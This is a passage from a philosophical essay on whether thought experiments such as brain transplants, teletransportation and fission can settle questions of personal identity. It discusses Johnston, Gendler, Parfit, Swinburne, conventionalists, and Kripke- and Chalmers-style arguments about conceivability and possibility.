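Shoemaker's Brownson case is a fair test of the objection because it is less remote than the teletransporter and he describes it in reasonable detail, though he still leaves a good deal unspecified.

| What the story leaves open | Could it change the verdict? |
|---|---|
| How common such operations are, and how the law treats them | Probably not, if we are judging a single patient |
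| How surgeons reconnect the nerves and prevent rejection | No, provided that they succeed |
| What Brown's family and friends believe | It might sway a reader, but it gives little reason to change a considered verdict |
| How closely Robinson's body resembles Brown's | Possibly, if the difference alters Brown's character; a cloned body would largely remove the problem |
| Whether a mind depends on signals from its original body | Yes, because the man who wakes up might not think or remember as Brown did |
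| What the brainstem does in the new body | Perhaps not, but it could change which theory the verdict supports |

The surgical details matter only if one of them makes the transplant impossible, and Hermida finds none that does. Surgeons have discussed transplanting whole heads. They would have to keep the brain supplied with oxygen and repair the spinal cord, which nobody can yet do fully. Transplanting the brain alone would be harder, because they would also have to reconnect the cranial nerves. Hermida regards these obstacles as technical.

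She takes the dependence on bodily signals more seriously. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that the self arises from a continual exchange between the brain and the internal organs. If he is right, cutting the connections between Brown's brain and his organs might destroy his self, though his brain might also establish a similar exchange with Robinson's organs. Shoemaker stipulates that the patient wakes up with Brown's memories and personality, and a reader who accepts this accepts an answer to a question that neuroscientists haven't settled.

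Since Shoemaker's surgeons move the whole brain, Brown's brainstem would now control the breathing and heartbeat of Robinson's body. Some animalists think that an organism continues wherever this control continues, and Hermida argues that on their view Brown the organism has moved too, losing most of his old matter and gaining Robinson's. An animalist of this kind can agree that Brownson is Brown, so that verdict no longer favours the psychological view over animalism.

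The two views disagree only if the surgeons move the cerebrum without the brainstem. Hermida accepts that this too is possible in principle, but she doubts that it would preserve the person. On Damasio's account, memory and the sense of having a life story rest on a more basic layer of bodily feeling, which arises mainly in the brainstem. The transplant would then join Brown's memories to Robinson's bodily feelings, and the body left behind might still feel something. Hermida mentions rats that continued to play after researchers removed their cortex early in life, and children with almost no cortex who smile when someone speaks to them. She acknowledges that most neuroscientists don't share her view of the brainstem, and that an adult who lost the cortex would probably become unresponsive.

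Few readers of a cerebrum story will have considered Hermida's points about the brainstem, and some might withdraw their verdict if they did. Others might accept all of those points and still insist that Brown is wherever his memories are. We could know which feelings would accompany the memories without knowing how much those feelings count towards being Brown.

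## The objection that our concept of a person covers only ordinary cases

Suppose a reader knew everything about Brown's operation, including exactly how his brain and his new body would affect each other, and still couldn't decide whether the man who wakes up is Brown. Some philosophers would blame our concept of a person, which people developed in a world where nobody changes bodies.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine stated this objection in a remark that is the epigraph of *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?* (Meier, 2022). He wondered whether philosophers respect the limits of "the method of science fiction". To ask what is logically required for someone to be the same person in unprecedented circumstances, he wrote, is to credit words with a "logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". People have needed to know, for example, who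 borrowed money or which child is theirs, but nobody has yet needed to trace a traveller whose body a scanner had destroyed.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had already made the similar point that we can use our concepts only if certain facts normally hold. Shopkeepers price cheese by weighing it, and the practice would be pointless if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no reason. In the same way, we can use "same person" as we do because people's looks, habits and memories usually stay together. Wittgenstein imagined a man who on even days remembers only the even days of his life, and on odd days only the odd ones. He thought our ordinary use of "person" does not commit us to saying either that two persons share this man's body or that they do not.

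Neither remark is enough to discredit the method of cases. In *Textbook Kripkeanism & the Open Texture of Concepts*, Yablo (1998) quotes Friedrich Waismann's view that no definition can settle every question of usage in advance, because some unforeseen factor may always turn up. That is probably true of most words, yet people often apply old words to new things without difficulty. The objection needs an account of how we apply the concept of a person and why that concept would fail in the philosophers' cases.

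### Johnston on rough generalisations

Mark Johnston, the Princeton philosopher who named the method of cases, offers such an account in The ORB's interview *Metaphysical Dangers, and the Danger of Metaphysics*. He objects to the argument from concept mastery because he thinks people can use "same person" competently without knowing, even implicitly, any necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it. He draws on David Lewis's distinction between a language as an abstract object, which assigns an exact meaning to every sentence, and what a community does when it speaks that language. Johnston argues that people can speak English without grasping those exact meanings.

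According to Johnston, we rely on rough generalisations that linguists and philosophers call generics, such as "Birds fly". This is true even though penguins don't fly, and a child who believes it can recognise nearly every bird in the garden. If she insisted that a penguin was not a bird, we would learn how she tells birds from other animals, but nothing about what a bird is.

Our generics about persons might include "a person keeps the same body" and "a person remembers what he did yesterday". In ordinary life these agree, so we understand one another without a rule for cases where they conflict. They do conflict in the teletransporter case. The Replica remembers pressing the button, which suggests that he is the traveller, but his body is only a few minutes old, which suggests that he isn't. A reader may still reach a firm verdict, but Johnston argues that it reveals a conceptual truth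 only if it came from a grasp of necessary and sufficient conditions. If it came from weighing two conflicting generics, it may show only which one influenced the reader more.

Something similar happened to the word "mother". A child's mother gives birth to it, and a child gets half its genes from its mother. Until doctors learned to implant an embryo from one woman's egg in another woman, both generalisations were true of the same woman. Someone who now feels sure that the genetic mother is the real one has discovered which generalisation carries more weight with her, not a rule that English speakers were following all along.

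Speakers sometimes extend a word correctly beyond the cases they learned it from. Most adults readily call a penguin a bird, but in that case biologists can explain what makes it one. If we had an equally good theory of persons, we could trust a judgment about the Replica that agreed with the theory, but we would then hardly need the judgment.

Beck's more modest conclusion, that our concept of a person does not require someone to keep the same body, largely survives this objection. Johnston could agree with it, because on his account the generics that guide us are not strict requirements. He objects to the further inference that a person could actually exchange one body for another.

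Johnston says we know a great deal about personal identity, and often we can simply see that someone is the person we met before. He also accepts some thought experiments. His interviewer raised the idea, which Williamson defends, that thought experiments rely on our ordinary ability to judge counterfactuals. Johnston replied that the respectable ones are strongly constrained by a causal or explanatory model. Without such a model, we are easily swayed. He suggests that after a long enough conversation about what Hannibal and Eisenhower had in common, we might say that Hannibal would have used the atomic bomb on Rome. By this standard, we can reasonably use Brown's operation to ask what the patient would remember, but not who he would be.

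### Human beings and human animals

Johnston's 1987 paper "Human Beings" proposed a different method. He observed that we usually have no trouble recognising one another from day to day, and asked what kind of thing we could be tracking so easily by our normal means. The fullest discussion of his answer is Robinson's *Human Beings, Human Animals, and Mentalistic Survival*.

Johnston treats mental continuity as evidence that someone is the same person, like matching fingerprints. A machine that copied your fingerprints onto a stranger's hands would not move you into the stranger's body. He thinks it is just as misguided to suppose that a machine could move you by copying the information in your brain into another brain. He suspects that people take this idea seriously partly because they still half-consciously picture the self as a featureless soul.

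An animalist could agree so far. But Johnston holds that each of us is a human being in a special sense, which is not identical with a human animal. The animal constitutes the human being, roughly as a single huge rock might constitute a mountain. If the rock cracked into pieces, it would no longer exist, but the mountain would. Similarly, a human being could outlive the animal if surgeons kept the brain alive in a vat or moved it into another body. On Johnston's view, Brown would therefore survive the transplant, whereas Parfit's traveller would die in the scanner.

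Johnston's argument for this view starts from memory. We recognise ourselves by remembering our experiences as our own, and we could apparently go on doing so even while doubting that we had bodies. This suggests that we use memory to keep track of minds. Johnston then claims that a person's mind cannot outlive the person, which he takes to be a conceptual truth if anything is. Finally, he argues that a mind is the functioning of a natural organ, the brain, rather than a separate thing. It follows that a person goes wherever their living brain goes.

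Robinson finds this suspicious. The argument uses memory because it seems to track minds better than animals, but Johnston then replaces the mind with the brain. Memory doesn't track brains any better than animals. People relied on their memories long before anyone knew what a brain was for. Robinson imagines doctors treating Alzheimer's disease by copying the information in damaged groups of brain cells onto silicon chips, until chips have replaced the whole brain. In that world, he says, memory would be a better guide to having the same organism than to having the same brain. If brain transplants became common instead, the reverse would be true. In the actual world, memory is an equally good guide to both, so it gives no reason to prefer human beings to human animals.

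Biology gives no reason to prefer Johnston's kind, "human being", to "human animal" either. Johnston has admitted that his kind could include a creature made by putting a living human brain into a tiger's body, and Robinson thinks "human animal" is plainly the more natural category. Robinson suspects that readers accept the human-being view because they already believe that a person would go with his brain, which is the sort of verdict Johnston had told them not to rely on.

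Robinson's other main complaint is that Johnston excludes the psychological view from the start by considering only natural units, such as organisms and organs, whose persistence can be described without mentioning mental life. However good Johnston's method is, it can't identify a kind of thing he has already left out, and he never properly defends this restriction. Respect for science doesn't seem to require it. There is no science of bricks, but we still accept that bricks exist, and we can follow a ripple across a pond although it passes through different water. A person might likewise be something whose mental life can pass from one piece of matter to another.

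Robinson leans toward the psychological view, but he argues here only that Johnston has failed to rule it out, and he seems to be right about that. As he notes, memory as it actually works is just as good a guide to persons if psychological theorists are right about what persons are. Ordinary recognition therefore fits all three theories and can't decide between them, which is the problem that led philosophers to invent strange cases.

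Johnston has since become less confident that anyone could find the answer. He used to regard our essence, if we have one, as a very difficult theoretical and empirical question, but in the interview he says that no empirical discovery will reveal it. There may be a fact about whether the traveller survives, but we may have no access to it. He now thinks, like Kant, that practical life may require us to take ourselves to have a certain nature. *Surviving Death, Again* (Johnston 2024) also refers to his later view that a person's embodiment over time depends partly on our own responses.

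### Gendler on exceptional cases

Tamar Gendler developed a related objection in "Exceptional Persons", a 1998 paper included in her collection *Intuition, Imagination, and Philosophical Methodology*. She argues that even if the concept of personal identity has necessary and sufficient conditions, we don't use them in everyday life. We rely on other features that reliably accompany identity, which causes no problems until we judge a case where some of those features are present and others are missing.

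A forester who judges the age of trees by their height will rarely be wrong in a plantation where every tree has grown in the same soil. On a cold mountainside, where some of the oldest trees are stunted, the same habit could lead her to call the oldest tree the youngest. Gendler's doctoral dissertation, *Imaginary Exceptions* (1996), makes a corresponding claim about concepts. Features that coincide only by luck can be central to how we organise a concept, and when an imagined case separates them, our judgements about it are often distorted or even inverted.

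Yet Gendler also argues that we need exceptional cases to tell accidental regularities from deeper ones. She defends one of Galileo's thought experiments as a source of new scientific knowledge. Her more specific complaint about the literature on persons is that philosophers ignore the explanatory role of contingent facts about how human beings come into existence. For instance, we are born, and nobody has ever come into being because an adult split in two.

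Gendler applied this to fission in *Personal identity and thought-experiments* (2002). Parfit argues that the patient would have reason to care about Lefty and Righty although he is neither of them, and concludes that identity is not what matters. Gendler allows that such concern could be reasonable without identity, but denies that this shows what matters in ordinary life, where identity may still explain why we care about our own futures. Similarly, a widow may be entitled to her late husband's pension, but it doesn't follow that pensions have nothing to do with the work people did to earn them.

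*Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity* claims that Gendler mishandles the central case she uses to illustrate the problem in "Exceptional Persons". If so, her general argument could still be sound, but she would lose her main evidence that the distortion affects our verdicts about persons. Showing that reliable signs have misled us in a particular case is much harder than agreeing that they can mislead us in unusual conditions, because we need some other way of finding the right answer. The forester can count a tree's rings, but nobody has an equivalent test for Brownson. Gendler's argument therefore gives us a reason to be less confident in a verdict, but doesn't show that the verdict is wrong.

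### Whether animalism escapes

The objection threatens the psychological view most, since most of the famous verdicts favour it. But it applies wherever the usual features of identity do not occur together, including in cases that favour rival views. Ninan (2021) discusses Bernard Williams's claim that imagining a certain body-switching case from the inside supports the bodily view. If readers' verdicts on the Replica are unreliable, so is the verdict on this case. The objection also applies to real cases. When a daughter at the bedside of a patient in a vegetative state says "that's still my mother", she is judging a case in which the body has continued and the mental life has not. On Johnston's account, her verdict may show only that the generic about bodies influenced her more than the one about minds.

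Animalists also have an argument that does not rely on strange cases. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) contends that anyone who rejects animalism must deny at least one of three claims: that there are human animals, that they can think, or that we are the thinking things located where we are. So if the objection succeeds, animalists lose some supporting verdicts but keep their main argument, while their opponents lose the transplant verdict, their best reason for resisting that argument.

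Robinson's remarks about constitution suggest a reply. In everyday speech, "I am an animal" might mean that an animal constitutes me, as the rock constitutes the mountain, rather than that I am identical with one. He thinks people who overlook this too readily attribute animalism to common sense. Anyone who gives this reply still has to explain why the person and the animal aren't two separate thinkers.

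Even if Olson's argument works, it shows what we are but not what we could survive. To work that out, animalists need to know what an animal can survive, and our experience of keeping track of dogs and horses doesn't cover every case. Olson thinks a human animal could in principle survive as a living brain outside its skull, but Johnston thinks it could not. Unless biology can settle the matter, they too are judging a case that ordinary life has not prepared them for.

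## The view that the cases reveal our beliefs and concerns, not a hidden fact

Parfit concedes that our concept of a person depends on certain background facts and may not apply once a story removes them. But he still thinks the stories are worth telling, because they show us "not what the truth is, but what we believe". Many readers are not indifferent to the teletransporter, for example, and Parfit wants to know what belief lies behind their reaction.

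Parfit's answer, in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* (1999), is that most of us are inclined to believe, even if we aren't aware of it, that our own identity must be determinate in every conceivable case. Suppose a patient learns that the person who wakes up after some bizarre operation tomorrow will be in pain. He may not know whether he will be that person, but he assumes that he either will or won't, and that the pain cannot be partly his.

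Parfit argues that this belief could be true only if each of us were something like a soul, which can't be divided and exists either completely or not at all. He thinks the idea makes sense, and he describes evidence that might have supported it. Suppose a Japanese woman seemed to remember life as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, and could say where she had buried a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons. If archaeologists found it there in undisturbed ground, and most people alive could make similar predictions, we might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries our memories. We have no such evidence, and we have a great deal of evidence that mental life depends on the brain. The imagined cases show that we hold the belief, but the evidence against it comes from elsewhere.

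If the cases are used only to reveal our beliefs, the method is much less vulnerable to Johnston's and Gendler's objections, because even a verdict that comes from an unreliable habit of thought shows what somebody believes. But a verdict used this way can't also count in favour of a theory of persons, and Parfit doesn't always keep to this restriction. He says that fission may help us decide what we in fact are, as well as what we believe ourselves to be, and his argument about fission starts from a verdict that he treats as true.

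### Questions that have no answer

Parfit's main case against determinacy is the Combined Spectrum. Someone could avoid the problem in his Physical Spectrum by saying that the patient always survives because his memories and character do, and in his Psychological Spectrum by saying that the patient always survives because his brain does. The Combined Spectrum removes both kinds of continuity together.

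In the first case, scientists do nothing to Parfit. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with cells that make him slightly more like Greta Garbo at thirty. The person who wakes up has lost some of Parfit's memories, has a few apparent memories of Garbo's life, and enjoys acting, which Parfit does not. In each later case, they replace more cells. In the last case, they destroy his whole body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

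Parfit clearly survives at the near end and clearly doesn't at the far end. If his identity is always determinate, there must be two neighbouring cases where a few extra cells and one more lost memory make the difference between life and death. As with the Physical Spectrum, performing the operations would not reveal where the borderline is. At some point the person who woke up would start to deny being Parfit, but we would have no reason to trust the denial. Parfit finds such a borderline too hard to believe in and concludes that the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer in the central cases.

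Parfit calls this question empty, because we could know everything about what will happen without answering it. If we know that several trees are growing together on a hill and are then told that they form a copse, we learn only about the word "copse". Likewise, someone who replaces half the components of an audio system doesn't need to investigate whether it is still the same system. Parfit thinks facts about persons are similar. His view, reductionism, is that once there is a brain and body, with various mental and physical events going on, nothing more is needed for a person to exist. A person is still distinct from these things, as a statue is distinct from its bronze, but there is no further fact about whether the person continues. By contrast, he thinks that whether a wriggling insect is in pain is a real question, even if we know all about its nerves and behaviour.

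Parfit's argument depends much less on our verdicts about the two ends of the spectrum, which almost everyone shares, than on the claim that there is no hidden borderline between them. Some philosophers, including Williamson, think that even "heap" has an exact boundary, so that removing one particular grain leaves something that is no longer a heap, although we can't know which grain. If they are right, identity could be determinate without souls. Parfit would then need to show why a hidden boundary is less acceptable for persons than for heaps, or reject it for both.

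Saying that some questions have no answer can also lead to contradictions. Parfit later proposed that a future person is the patient if he alone is psychologically continuous with the patient, because he has enough of the patient's brain. If he has neither this continuity nor enough of the brain, he is not the patient. In all other cases there is no answer. Olson (2015), in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, imagines surgeons who transplant the two halves of a brain into different heads but erase one of them. The man with the intact half is definitely the patient. The man with the erased half has enough of the brain but none of the psychology, so by Parfit's rule there is no answer about whether he is the patient. But he is definitely not the man with the intact half, so he is definitely not the patient. Parfit's rule therefore needs repair, though some questions about identity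 may still have no answer.

Many readers will still feel that there has to be a hidden fact. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) offers an argument for this. Suppose it were indeterminate whether I am Q, who is looking at a white room. Then it would be indeterminate whether I see a white room, which seems impossible. The course notes add, "Maybe I should believe in immaterial souls!" Parfit would reply that somebody sees the room, and that the only open question is whether to call that person "me".

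### Swinburne's argument for a soul

Richard Swinburne accepts Parfit's link between determinacy and souls but reasons in the opposite direction. He is sure that there is always an answer, so he concludes that we have souls. In *No Work for a Theory of Personal Identity*, Schwenkler (2021) sets out Swinburne's argument, in which surgeons transplant half of the brain of a woman, Alexandra, into the body of another woman who has lost half of hers.

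1. The person who wakes up either is Alexandra or is not.
2. Something about her must make the difference.
3. It can't be a physical part, because she would have the same parts, with the same histories, either way.
4. It can't be a mental or physical property, because she would have the same properties either way.
5. So it must be a part that is not physical, which we may call a soul.

Schwenkler points out that the third and fourth steps assume too much. Neither "she is Alexandra" nor "she is not Alexandra" contradicts itself, but it doesn't follow that either could be true of someone with exactly these parts and properties. "Water contains no hydrogen" doesn't contradict itself either, but it can't be true. A philosopher who rejects souls can say that the physical facts determine whether the woman is Alexandra, even if we can't tell from the story whether she is.

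Schwenkler also doubts that we should rely so heavily on an imagined operation. We don't know that surgeons could separate a brain neatly from the rest of the nervous system. If they had to take many of the nerves and sense organs with it, the operation would begin to look like giving a person a new skeleton. We also don't know that the brain's memories would survive its removal. Even if a woman woke up delighted to have survived, he thinks she might be deluded and have existed for only a few hours.

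Schwenkler's doubts about surgery are a weaker challenge to Swinburne than his objection to the inference, because Swinburne could look for a less demanding example. Swinburne's conviction that there must be an answer doesn't depend on brain transplants. He takes that conviction as evidence about persons, while Parfit takes it as evidence about the people who have it. Schwenkler doesn't think we need to choose between these views. He suggests that the concept of a person's continued existence may have no analysis at all. In that case, we can say only such things as that a later person is the earlier one if she either remembers or has forgotten what the earlier one did.

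### The fission argument

Parfit also argues against the belief that identity is what matters in survival, meaning that it gives us our reason for special concern about our own futures. He returns to the fission case, and his conclusion depends on several kinds of claim.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. The patient would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a new body. | A verdict, the one that favours Brownson's claim to be Brown |
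| 2. People can survive with half a brain. | Medical evidence, and the ordinary verdict that these patients are still themselves |
| 3. So he would survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other. | An inference from steps 1 and 2 |
| 4. If surgeons move both halves, two people wake up. | A verdict about how to count people |
| 5. He cannot be identical to both. | The logic of identity |
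| 6. He is not just one of them, since neither has the better claim. | The symmetry of the story, and the assumption that no soul breaks the tie |
| 7. So he is neither of them. | Logic, from steps 4 to 6 |
| 8. His relation to each contains everything in his relation to the sole survivor in step 3. | The description of the case |
| 9. The existence of a second successor cannot remove what matters. | A judgement about value |
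| 10. So identity is not what matters. | Logic, from steps 3 and 7 to 9 |

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) states the principle as "More you-ish stuff around can't take you from survival to non-survival." If survival requires identity, this principle leads to the contradiction that one patient is two people. Parfit avoids the contradiction by applying the principle to what matters rather than to identity. The patient loses his identity, but dying is only one way to lose it. Parfit compares someone who regards fission as death to a man who thinks a drug that would double his years of life would kill him.

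Parfit also expresses the point as a formula, PI = R + U. PI is personal identity, R is psychological continuity or connectedness with the right kind of cause, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between the patient and only one future person. Fission removes U and leaves R. Parfit allows that U may have some value, since both successors would want to write the book the patient was planning, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. But if the patient had wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each successor could take up one of those careers. Parfit thinks that what matters most must be the intrinsic nature of the patient's relation to each successor, which a second successor doesn't change.

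The verdict in step 1 is easy to challenge, and an animalist would reject it. Parfit says in the 1971 paper that readers who disagree with the verdict "are not making a mistake", but that his argument would need a different case for them. This fits the use of cases to examine what people believe. So the argument shows people who share the verdict that their beliefs conflict, but gives others no reason to accept its conclusion.

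David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, denies that there was only one patient. He holds that two people existed all along and shared everything until the operation. Each of them is identical to one successor, so identity and what matters always go together, though this is a strange way of counting patients. Parfit objects that Lewis has to misrepresent our ordinary desire to survive. If one successor dies soon after the operation and the other lives for many years, then before the operation two people had the same hope of a long life, and only one of them got it.

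### Whether fission changes ordinary concern

According to *Johnston on fission* (2004), Johnston holds that it is indeterminate who the patient is after fission, and that the case has no implications for value in the actual world. If he is right about the indeterminacy, step 7 is false, because the patient is not definitely absent. Even if concern for both successors is reasonable, people who never divide could still have reason to care about their futures because those futures are their own, as Gendler's comparison with the widow's pension suggests.

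*Johnston on fission* contests Johnston's account of the case, including his claim that it would be arbitrary to let the patient's identity depend on anything beyond the patient's relation to one successor. Step 7 seems to need such dependence. The man with the left half would have been the patient if surgeons had destroyed the right half, so whether he is the patient depends on what happens to the right half. But Gendler's point would support Johnston's conclusion about everyday concern even if Johnston is wrong about who the patient is.

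Parfit therefore needs an argument that doesn't use fission, and he has one. Suppose all of a patient's brain cells have a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. They could do this in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting its replacement. Or they could remove the whole brain first and then insert all the new parts. On the narrow psychological view, which requires the same brain to continue, the patient survives the hundred small operations but not the single large one. Yet the only difference is whether the surgeons alternate between removing and inserting. Parfit thinks this difference can't matter in itself, and he concludes that if the patient's death consists only in this difference, his death doesn't matter either.

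Johnston replies that the order of the steps might matter because it determines whether the patient lives. He adds that if physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about particles, which have no importance in themselves, so Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. Parfit answers that he means a closer relation than the one between people and particles. Anyone who understood the concept of a person and knew the facts about someone's bodily and mental continuity could work out the facts about identity, but nobody could work out all the relevant facts about a person from the movements of particles in the same way.

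This answers the charge that nothing would matter, but it assumes reductionism. If there is a further fact about whether the patient lives, the order of the operations could affect something important. Parfit uses the Combined Spectrum to argue against such a fact, so his case against ordinary concern relies more on that spectrum than on fission.

### Whether survival is partly up to us

Parfit thinks that once we know what will happen, choosing whether to call someone "me" changes nothing important. Conventionalists give our attitudes a larger role. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* defines conventionalism as the view that personal identity depends in some sense on our beliefs, desires, social practices or use of language. On this view, a reader who says she would survive the teletransporter may be expressing an attitude that helps make it true.

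David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, defend a strong version of this view. They compare persons to nations. Land and people make a nation only when certain practices are in place. Likewise, they argue, a person requires both a conscious being of some kind and practices such as anticipating the future, planning for it and taking responsibility for the past. On their view, a human organism with no concern for its future would not be a person.

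In everyday life these practices are settled. We care in a special way about future people who are continuous with us in both body and mind, and we hardly notice that this is a practice. Teletransportation separates the two kinds of continuity, and our practices don't yet cover that case. If we came to anticipate the lives of people who had our psychology but not our bodies, we would become beings who survive teletransportation. On this account, we should expect people to disagree about the Replica while our practices are unsettled, even if neither side has missed a fact.

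In *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time*, Trenton Merricks (2001) asks who honestly fears "death by paradigm shift". Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that a decree could not destroy anyone. If a law declared that brown-haired people were not persons, they would go on planning and hoping as before, and they would still be persons unless they lost those attitudes. Some of the relevant practices may be built into the brain, so we couldn't change them at will. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller claim only to have shown that our concept of a person could work this way, not that it does.

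Olson (1997) raises a more basic difficulty in *Relativism and Persistence*. Jane steps into a teletransporter. We say that she has perished, and people with a different practice say that she has survived. If both statements are true, how can they be consistent? Calling the matter vague doesn't help, because then neither statement is completely true. Olson considers three ways out.

Strictly speaking, there might be no people, only particles arranged in a human way. Canadians and Americans could then disagree about whether Jane survived as harmlessly as they might disagree about whether an army with all new soldiers is the same army. But the conventionalist would have to explain how there can be thoughts if nobody thinks them. Alternatively, Jane might survive by one standard and not by another, as someone can be tall in one country and not in its neighbour. But if Jane's supposed successor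 is asleep an hour later, the conventionalist would have to either say whether Jane is asleep or give up the idea of being the same thing outright, and not just by some standard. Or perhaps two people sharing one body stepped into the machine, and each community uses "Jane" for a different one. But then many people would be sitting in every occupied chair, one for each possible practice, and none of them could know which one he was.

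Olson's argument works best against the view that observers decide whether Jane survives. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think that social practices matter only through their effects on a person's own attitudes, so Jane's practices would decide, and the two communities could not both be right. This also gives the right result in Beck's story, in which surgeons transplant a woman's cerebrum. A society that treats the body left behind as the original woman cannot make her stay there if she is disposed to identify with the recipient. But Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that human organisms exist as well as persons, and that an organism can exist without the practices that a person needs. If the organism in Jane's chair can think, the chair still seems to hold two thinkers, and Jane needs some way of knowing which she is. *Diachronic Self-making*, which defends the view that each person's persistence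 is up to that person, accepts that people can overlap.

If Jane's attitudes determine whether she survives teletransportation, her own verdict is much better evidence than a philosopher's, though it can still be wrong. She might say that she would happily be teletransported and then, when about to enter the machine, find that she could not look forward to anything on Mars. On this view, her survival depends on what she actually anticipates and plans for, and her answer to a story is only a rough guide to that. A stranger's verdict on her case is even weaker evidence, since a stranger with different attitudes might survive a journey that she would not.

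## Whether imagining a case shows that it is possible

Anyone who uses the teletransporter to refute a theory of what persons are, and not just to find out what people believe, needs to know whether the machine could exist. Often the only evidence that it could is that we can imagine the case. René Descartes relied on this kind of evidence in 1641.

1. I could exist without my body.
2. My body could not exist without itself.
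3. So I am not my body.

The argument is valid. If I were my body, then anything possible for me would be possible for my body, but together the two premises imply that this is false. The conclusion is about what I am now, even if I have never been without a body and never will be. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the first premise, which people accept because they can imagine seeing and thinking without a body.

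The body-switching stories support a parallel argument.

1. I could leave this organism behind and carry on with another body.
2. This organism could not leave itself behind.
3. So I am not this organism.

A defender of the psychological view can use the argument against animalism without appealing to a soul, and can add that my mental life is what would go with me.

We know some things are possible without imagining them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality*, most philosophers hold that whatever is actual is possible. So when a patient survives the removal of one brain hemisphere, we know that people can live with only the other. But no one has observed a person leaving a body or switching bodies.

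### Water and H2O

Kripke's work on necessity gave philosophers a reason to doubt the natural thought that a situation is possible if we can imagine it clearly and find no contradiction in it. *Counter Conceivability Again* (2018) describes the conception that followed from this work, on which possibility and necessity are grounded "in the natures of what we talk and think about", and a competent speaker may know nothing of those natures.

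The reasoning depends on what Kripke called rigid designators, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation we use them to describe. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because somebody else might have invented them first. Kripke argued that "water" and "H2O" are both rigid, so if water is H2O, it is H2O in every possible situation. Yet chemists had to discover by experiment that water is H2O.

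Before chemists discovered that water is H2O, people could apparently imagine it having some other composition. Kripke thought they were imagining something possible but misdescribing it. There could be a planet whose lakes contain a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else, which philosophers call XYZ. That liquid would resemble water but would not be water.

Suppose that human beings are material things and could not have been anything else. Then "I am material", like "water is H2O", is necessarily true, but nobody can find this out just by reflecting. We should therefore expect people to be able to imagine being immaterial even if it is impossible. And if they could imagine it whether or not Descartes was right, the fact that they can is very little evidence for his first premise.

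David Chalmers thinks that a strong link between conceivability and possibility holds despite Kripke's examples. On his test, we must be able to imagine a situation in which the statement is true, fill in any missing detail, and find that it stands up to ideal reflection. Failing to notice a contradiction is not enough. Some stories fail this test. Suppose infinitely many reapers are waiting for you, one set to strike at 1:00, another at 12:30, another at 12:15 and so on, and each will kill you if you are still alive. You cannot live past noon, because some reaper would already have struck. But no reaper can kill you, because an earlier one would already have done so.

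Chalmers also distinguishes two ways of judging an imagined situation. If we suppose that the XYZ planet turns out to be our own, water turns out not to be H2O. If we treat the planet as a way things might have been, given that our water is H2O, it has no water. He argues that if a statement is ideally conceivable, some possible situation makes it true when judged in the first way.

This isn't enough for Descartes's argument. If Chalmers is right, there is a possible world such that, if it turned out to be ours, we would turn out to be immaterial. But if we are in fact material, it doesn't follow that we could have been immaterial, just as the XYZ planet doesn't show that our water could have lacked hydrogen.

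### Imagining from the inside

Kripke's explanation fits water better than it fits persons. Once we learn that water is H2O, we can see that the liquid on the other planet was never water. But people who become convinced that they are material can still imagine having no body just as vividly. Clas Weber tries to explain this in *De Se Modal Illusions* ("de se" is Latin for "about oneself").

He begins with the difference between imagining from the outside and from the inside. You can picture someone skiing down a slope, perhaps yourself, as a spectator would see it, or you can imagine being the skier and seeing the slope drop away in front of you. People can imagine almost anything from the inside. They can imagine being an immaterial soul, Napoleon, a beetle or a conscious teapot. They can imagine surviving fission as Lefty, and also as Righty. They can imagine being Julius Caesar, then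 Marie Curie, then Angela Merkel, and they can just as easily imagine ceasing to exist during Merkel's second term as chancellor, when someone else takes over her body.

Weber describes what such a person is imagining with centred worlds, which he takes from David Lewis. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and a centred world is a possible world with an individual marked in it. Ninan (2009), in *Persistence and the First-Person Perspective*, introduces the idea with a football match. Suppose you could imagine, in every detail, a world in which the New England Patriots beat the New York Giants in the Super Bowl. You could imagine it as a spectator, or imagine being the winning quarterback, Tom Brady, or the losing one, Eli Manning. The world is the same each time, so a full description of what you imagine must also include whose position you are in. Weber marks a time as well,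 and writes a centred world as ⟨i, t, w⟩, for an individual, a time and a world.

Nobody really imagines every detail, so what a person imagines is a set of centred worlds. For someone who imagines being happy, the set is

{⟨i, t, w⟩ : i is happy at t in w}.

This set includes every possible happy individual and does not single out the person doing the imagining. Two people who each imagine being happy are therefore imagining the same thing. Each feels involved because each takes up the position of the happy individual. Weber calls this act imaginative self-ascription, and it is not part of the imagined scene.

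If we remove the marks from these centred worlds, we are left with ordinary possible worlds that each contain a happy individual. So imagining being happy supports the claim that someone could be happy. In general, imagining being F supports

someone could be F,

and does not support

I could be F.

Imagining life without a body therefore shows at most that there could be a conscious being with no body, which a materialist about human beings can accept. People can also imagine things that are uncontroversially impossible. A woman can imagine being Napoleon, but she could not have been him, because two different people could not have been one person.

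The account also explains why learning about ourselves doesn't change what we can imagine. When someone tries to picture water without hydrogen, her knowledge about water interferes, because water is part of what she pictures. Her beliefs about what she is don't interfere in this way when she imagines having no body, because she is not part of what she pictures.

### Stringing lives together

Body switching takes time, so Weber represents it by a sequence of centred worlds that the reader takes up one after another. For the prince and the cobbler, the sequence might be

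⟨prince, t1, w⟩, ⟨prince, t2, w⟩, ⟨cobbler, t3, w⟩, ⟨cobbler, t4, w⟩.

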